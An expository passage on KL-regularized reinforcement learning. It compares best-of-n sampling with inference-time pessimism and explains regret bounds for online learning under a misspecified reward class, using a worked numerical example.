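Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and inference-time pessimism on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. As n increased, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while pessimism did not show this decline. Pessimism also reached a higher peak in some of their other tests. However, its results depended on a good choice of β. In theory, best-of-n can match pessimism's rate if n is well chosen and no response is much more likely under the comparison policy than under the starting model.

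### Learning while new ratings arrive

Pessimism makes sense when the data are fixed, but a learner that receives a new rating after every response can be optimistic, because trying an overrated response reveals the mistake. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, from June 2026, studies this situation when the reward class may not contain the true reward function. Like LinUCB, the learner fits a reward function to all past ratings and adds a bonus for uncertainty. It then samples a response from the policy that is optimal for these estimates under the KL penalty.

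Here ε is the misspecification level, measured as a maximum, and the stated bound on the extra regret over T rounds is of order

ε²T/β.

Without the penalty, a wrong linear model can add regret in proportion to ε rather than ε², because a small error in the estimated rewards can switch the learner completely from one response to another. The penalty makes that shift gradual. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two responses, whose true rewards are 0.495 and 0.505. A learner whose estimates are wrong by 0.01 might swap the two values. Without a penalty, it would always give the worse response and lose 0.01 per round. With a β of 1, it gives the better response 49.75% of the time, compared with 50.25% for the best policy under the penalty. Small changes in probability have almost no effect near the maximum of the penalized objective, so the learner loses only 0.00005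 per round.

Part of this improvement comes from measuring regret against the policy that is best for the true reward minus the KL penalty, which also gives the worse response almost half the time. Compared with always giving the better response, the learner still loses about 0.005 in reward per round. Weakening the penalty brings the comparison policy closer to the best response but raises the bound. With an ε of 0.01 and a β of 0.001, the extra term is 0.1 per round, ignoring constants, which is more than the 0.02 a learner would lose by following the best reward function in the class without any penalty.

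The bound on the extra regret also grows with the length of the task. If each round has H steps, each with its own penalty, the bound is of order H³ε²T/β, where ε now measures errors in predicting long-run reward. Going from one step to ten therefore multiplies the bound by 1,000.

The algorithm needs ε as an input, which it adds to the bonus so that it never underestimates a reward. If the designer's value for ε is too low, the proof no longer works. If it is too high, the learner explores more than it needs to, and the bound grows with the square of the assumed value. Combining the algorithm with a meta-algorithm like those for contextual bandits could remove the need to know ε, but *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* gives no regret bound for this combination. It also leaves heavy-tailed reward errors to future work.
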